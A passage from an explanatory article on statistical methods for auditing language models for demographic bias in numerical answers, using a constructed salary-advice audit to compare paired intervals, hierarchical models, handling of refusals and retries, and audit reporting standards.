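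A mixed model is still useful because it estimates the sources of variation separately. In NIST's example, a group of models scored about 83% on two tasks, word problems about tables of penguins and questions about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacy task, but scores varied more from question to question.

The table shows how the four approaches treat the 12 jobs.

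| Approach | Main assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, paired differences | Enough pairs for a normal approximation | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, t interval | Differences roughly normal | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| HiBayES, broad prior | Gaps in different jobs come from one distribution | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| HiBayES, sceptical prior | Gaps above $2,000 unlikely before seeing the data | −0.2 to 2.1 |
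| NIST, these 12 jobs only | No claim about other jobs | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| NIST, mixed model with a varying gap | The jobs are a random sample | 0.1 to 2.9 |

The approaches differ less than their advocates' criticisms of each other suggest. With any of them, an auditor can use the matching and treat the job, not the run, as the unit when the claim is about jobs in general. The important choices are whether to treat the 12 jobs as the whole target and how strong a prior to use. For a balanced audit with one difference per pair, the t interval is the simplest defensible method. Mixed or hierarchical models are worthwhile when prompts have unequal numbers of answers, when the design has several layers such as fields, jobs and wordings, or when the auditor wants an estimate for each job.

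### Scales with limits and answers with two peaks

Salaries have no practical upper limit, but probabilities and essay scores do. Suppose an audit asks for a probability with 16 prompts, and the averages for the prompts have a mean of 97% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The ordinary t interval runs from 92.7% to 101.3%, which includes impossible values. An auditor can instead calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert the end points back:

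- **Log-odds of the mean:** ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48
- **Standard error on that scale:** 0.02 / (0.97 × 0.03) = 0.69
- **Interval:** 3.48 ± 2.13 × 0.69, or 88.2% to 99.3%

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an interval of this type, the logit-t, for continuous scores between 0 and 1 in tests with 15 to 100 items. The 12-job audit is just below that range. The paper recommends a Bayesian method for paired differences when ratings are on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and the Wilson interval for a single proportion of yes-or-no answers.

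An interval cannot correct for a scale that is too short. If a model gives both versions of an essay the top score, the difference is zero even if the model would have rated one version higher on a longer scale. An auditor who sees many answers at the limit of the scale should report how many there were and, if possible, add harder cases.

The mean can also mislead when the answers have two peaks. If the differences had been zero in nine jobs and $6,000 in the other three, the mean would still be $1,500, and the t interval would run from about −$200 to $3,200. But "about $1,500 more for Daniel" would describe none of the jobs, and the useful finding would be that the gap appears in only three of them. A hierarchical model that assumes one bell curve would shrink those three gaps towards the others and partly hide the pattern.

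Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern in GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, an AI model either succeeded in all attempts or failed in all of them. A standard statistical model for counts of successes predicts more tasks with mixed results, so they used a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate. In a salary audit, a beta-binomial model could describe how often each prompt produces the higher of two common figures.

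### Refusals and retries

Some runs produce no usable number, for example because the model refuses, asks for more information or hits a length limit, or because the connection fails. In a small audit, the result can depend on how a few such runs are handled. Suppose the model refused every time it received Laura's prompt for the job with the $5,000 gap. The mean of the other 11 differences is 1.2, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.5, so the disparity is no longer significant. If the refusals had instead affected the job with the $2,000 gap in Laura's favour, the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.1.

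Requiring a minimum number of valid answers per questionnaire can exclude much more data than the refusals alone. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model filled in a personality questionnaire 15 times and refused 37 of 1,500 questions (2.5%). The researchers treated refusals as missing and did not replace them with estimates. They kept a questionnaire only if every trait had at least 14 valid answers out of 16, which excluded a third of the questionnaires.

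A refusal can also contain a number. If a model declines to advise Laura but mentions that marketing managers usually earn $110,000 to $130,000, a program that extracts the first number will record $110,000 as her salary. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) dealt with this problem in ratings of social norms. GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 requests, sometimes giving a general rating instead of one for the society in question. The researchers accepted only bare numbers, so that general ratings would not be counted as ratings for a particular society.

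Less obvious refusals need a rule too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) detected refusals by keyword, had people check a sample without seeing the other results, and counted requests for clarification as "soft refusals". In a salary audit, "How much experience does she have?" would count as one. If a model responds this way more often for Laura than for Daniel, that is itself a disparity, so an auditor should report refusals separately for each arm. Refusals tend to come from the same few prompts, so the pair is again the unit for testing whether the refusal rates differ.

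Resubmitting a prompt until the model gives a number leaves the same bias as dropping refusals, because both average only the runs in which the model answered. If the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have given Laura a low figure, both methods make the gap look too small.

Retries are harmless when the failure has nothing to do with the answer, as with a lost connection. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical safety, allowed retries only for technical failures defined beforehand. The researchers retried with the same input and settings, never replaced an answer because of its content, and recorded the number of retries. They kept answers cut off by the length limit in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis without them to see whether the results changed.

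In the study of social norms, the researchers had promised to retry failed requests up to three times, but they did not retry 84 that failed or came back empty. They disclosed this and showed that every affected prompt still had four of its five answers. An earlier version of the same data had a more serious fault, which left only 15.6% of 67,340 requests with a rating. The researchers could repair the data because they had saved every reply in full, but they had already based preregistered hypotheses on the faulty results.

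### What an audit report should publish

Governments have begun to agree on the basics. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks testers to keep full records of inputs and outputs and to report results with standard errors or intervals. It considers preregistration good practice and advises testers to read samples of the answers, because averages can hide refusals and formatting errors. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, adds that testers should state the purpose of the test and any ties to the developer. Neither document is specifically about salary audits or matched prompts, but together with the statistical advice they suggest what an audit of numerical answers should publish:

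- every prompt and raw answer, including refusals and failed requests, in the order of collection and with dates
- the exact model version, the provider, the settings, any system fingerprint and the version of the auditor's code
- the rule for turning text into numbers and the rules for refusals and retries, with the number of each per arm
- the number of pairs, runs per arm and groups of related prompts, and how the auditor chose the prompts
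- the run-to-run standard deviation and the standard error of the gap, under separate names
- the gap for each pair as well as the average
- the unit of analysis, the population that the claim covers, the type of interval and any prior
- the analysis plan, the date on which the auditor fixed it, and every departure from it

The two measures of spread need separate labels because neither can replace the other. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether models can spot money laundering, lists the standard deviation between runs beside the standard error from sampling the cases, and neither was consistently larger.

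Reports should give an interval for the difference itself, not just one for each arm. ISED recommends intervals for almost all tests. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. ISED suggests that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think one model is better. This warning is useful for separate tests, but relying on overlap can hide a difference between matched prompts, as Laura's and Daniel's intervals show. Miller's suggested table avoids this problem by listing the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

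For the constructed audit, the main result could read: "Across 12 jobs, the model suggested $1,500 more for Daniel than for Laura (95% interval $100 to $2,900, t interval on 12 paired differences, five runs per arm). The run-to-run standard deviation was $2,000. The gap ranged from $2,000 in Laura's favour to $5,000 in Daniel's." A reader interested only in these 12 jobs could calculate the narrower interval from the same figures.

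If an auditor publishes every prompt, developers may later train models on them, and repeating the audit would then reveal little about how the models treat other prompts. ISED therefore proposes keeping part of a test set private. An auditor can withhold the wording of some pairs but still publish the models' numerical answers to them, so that others can check the interval. Trusted outsiders can inspect the private prompts, and the auditor can use them to test whether a later model's gap has shrunk only on the published ones.
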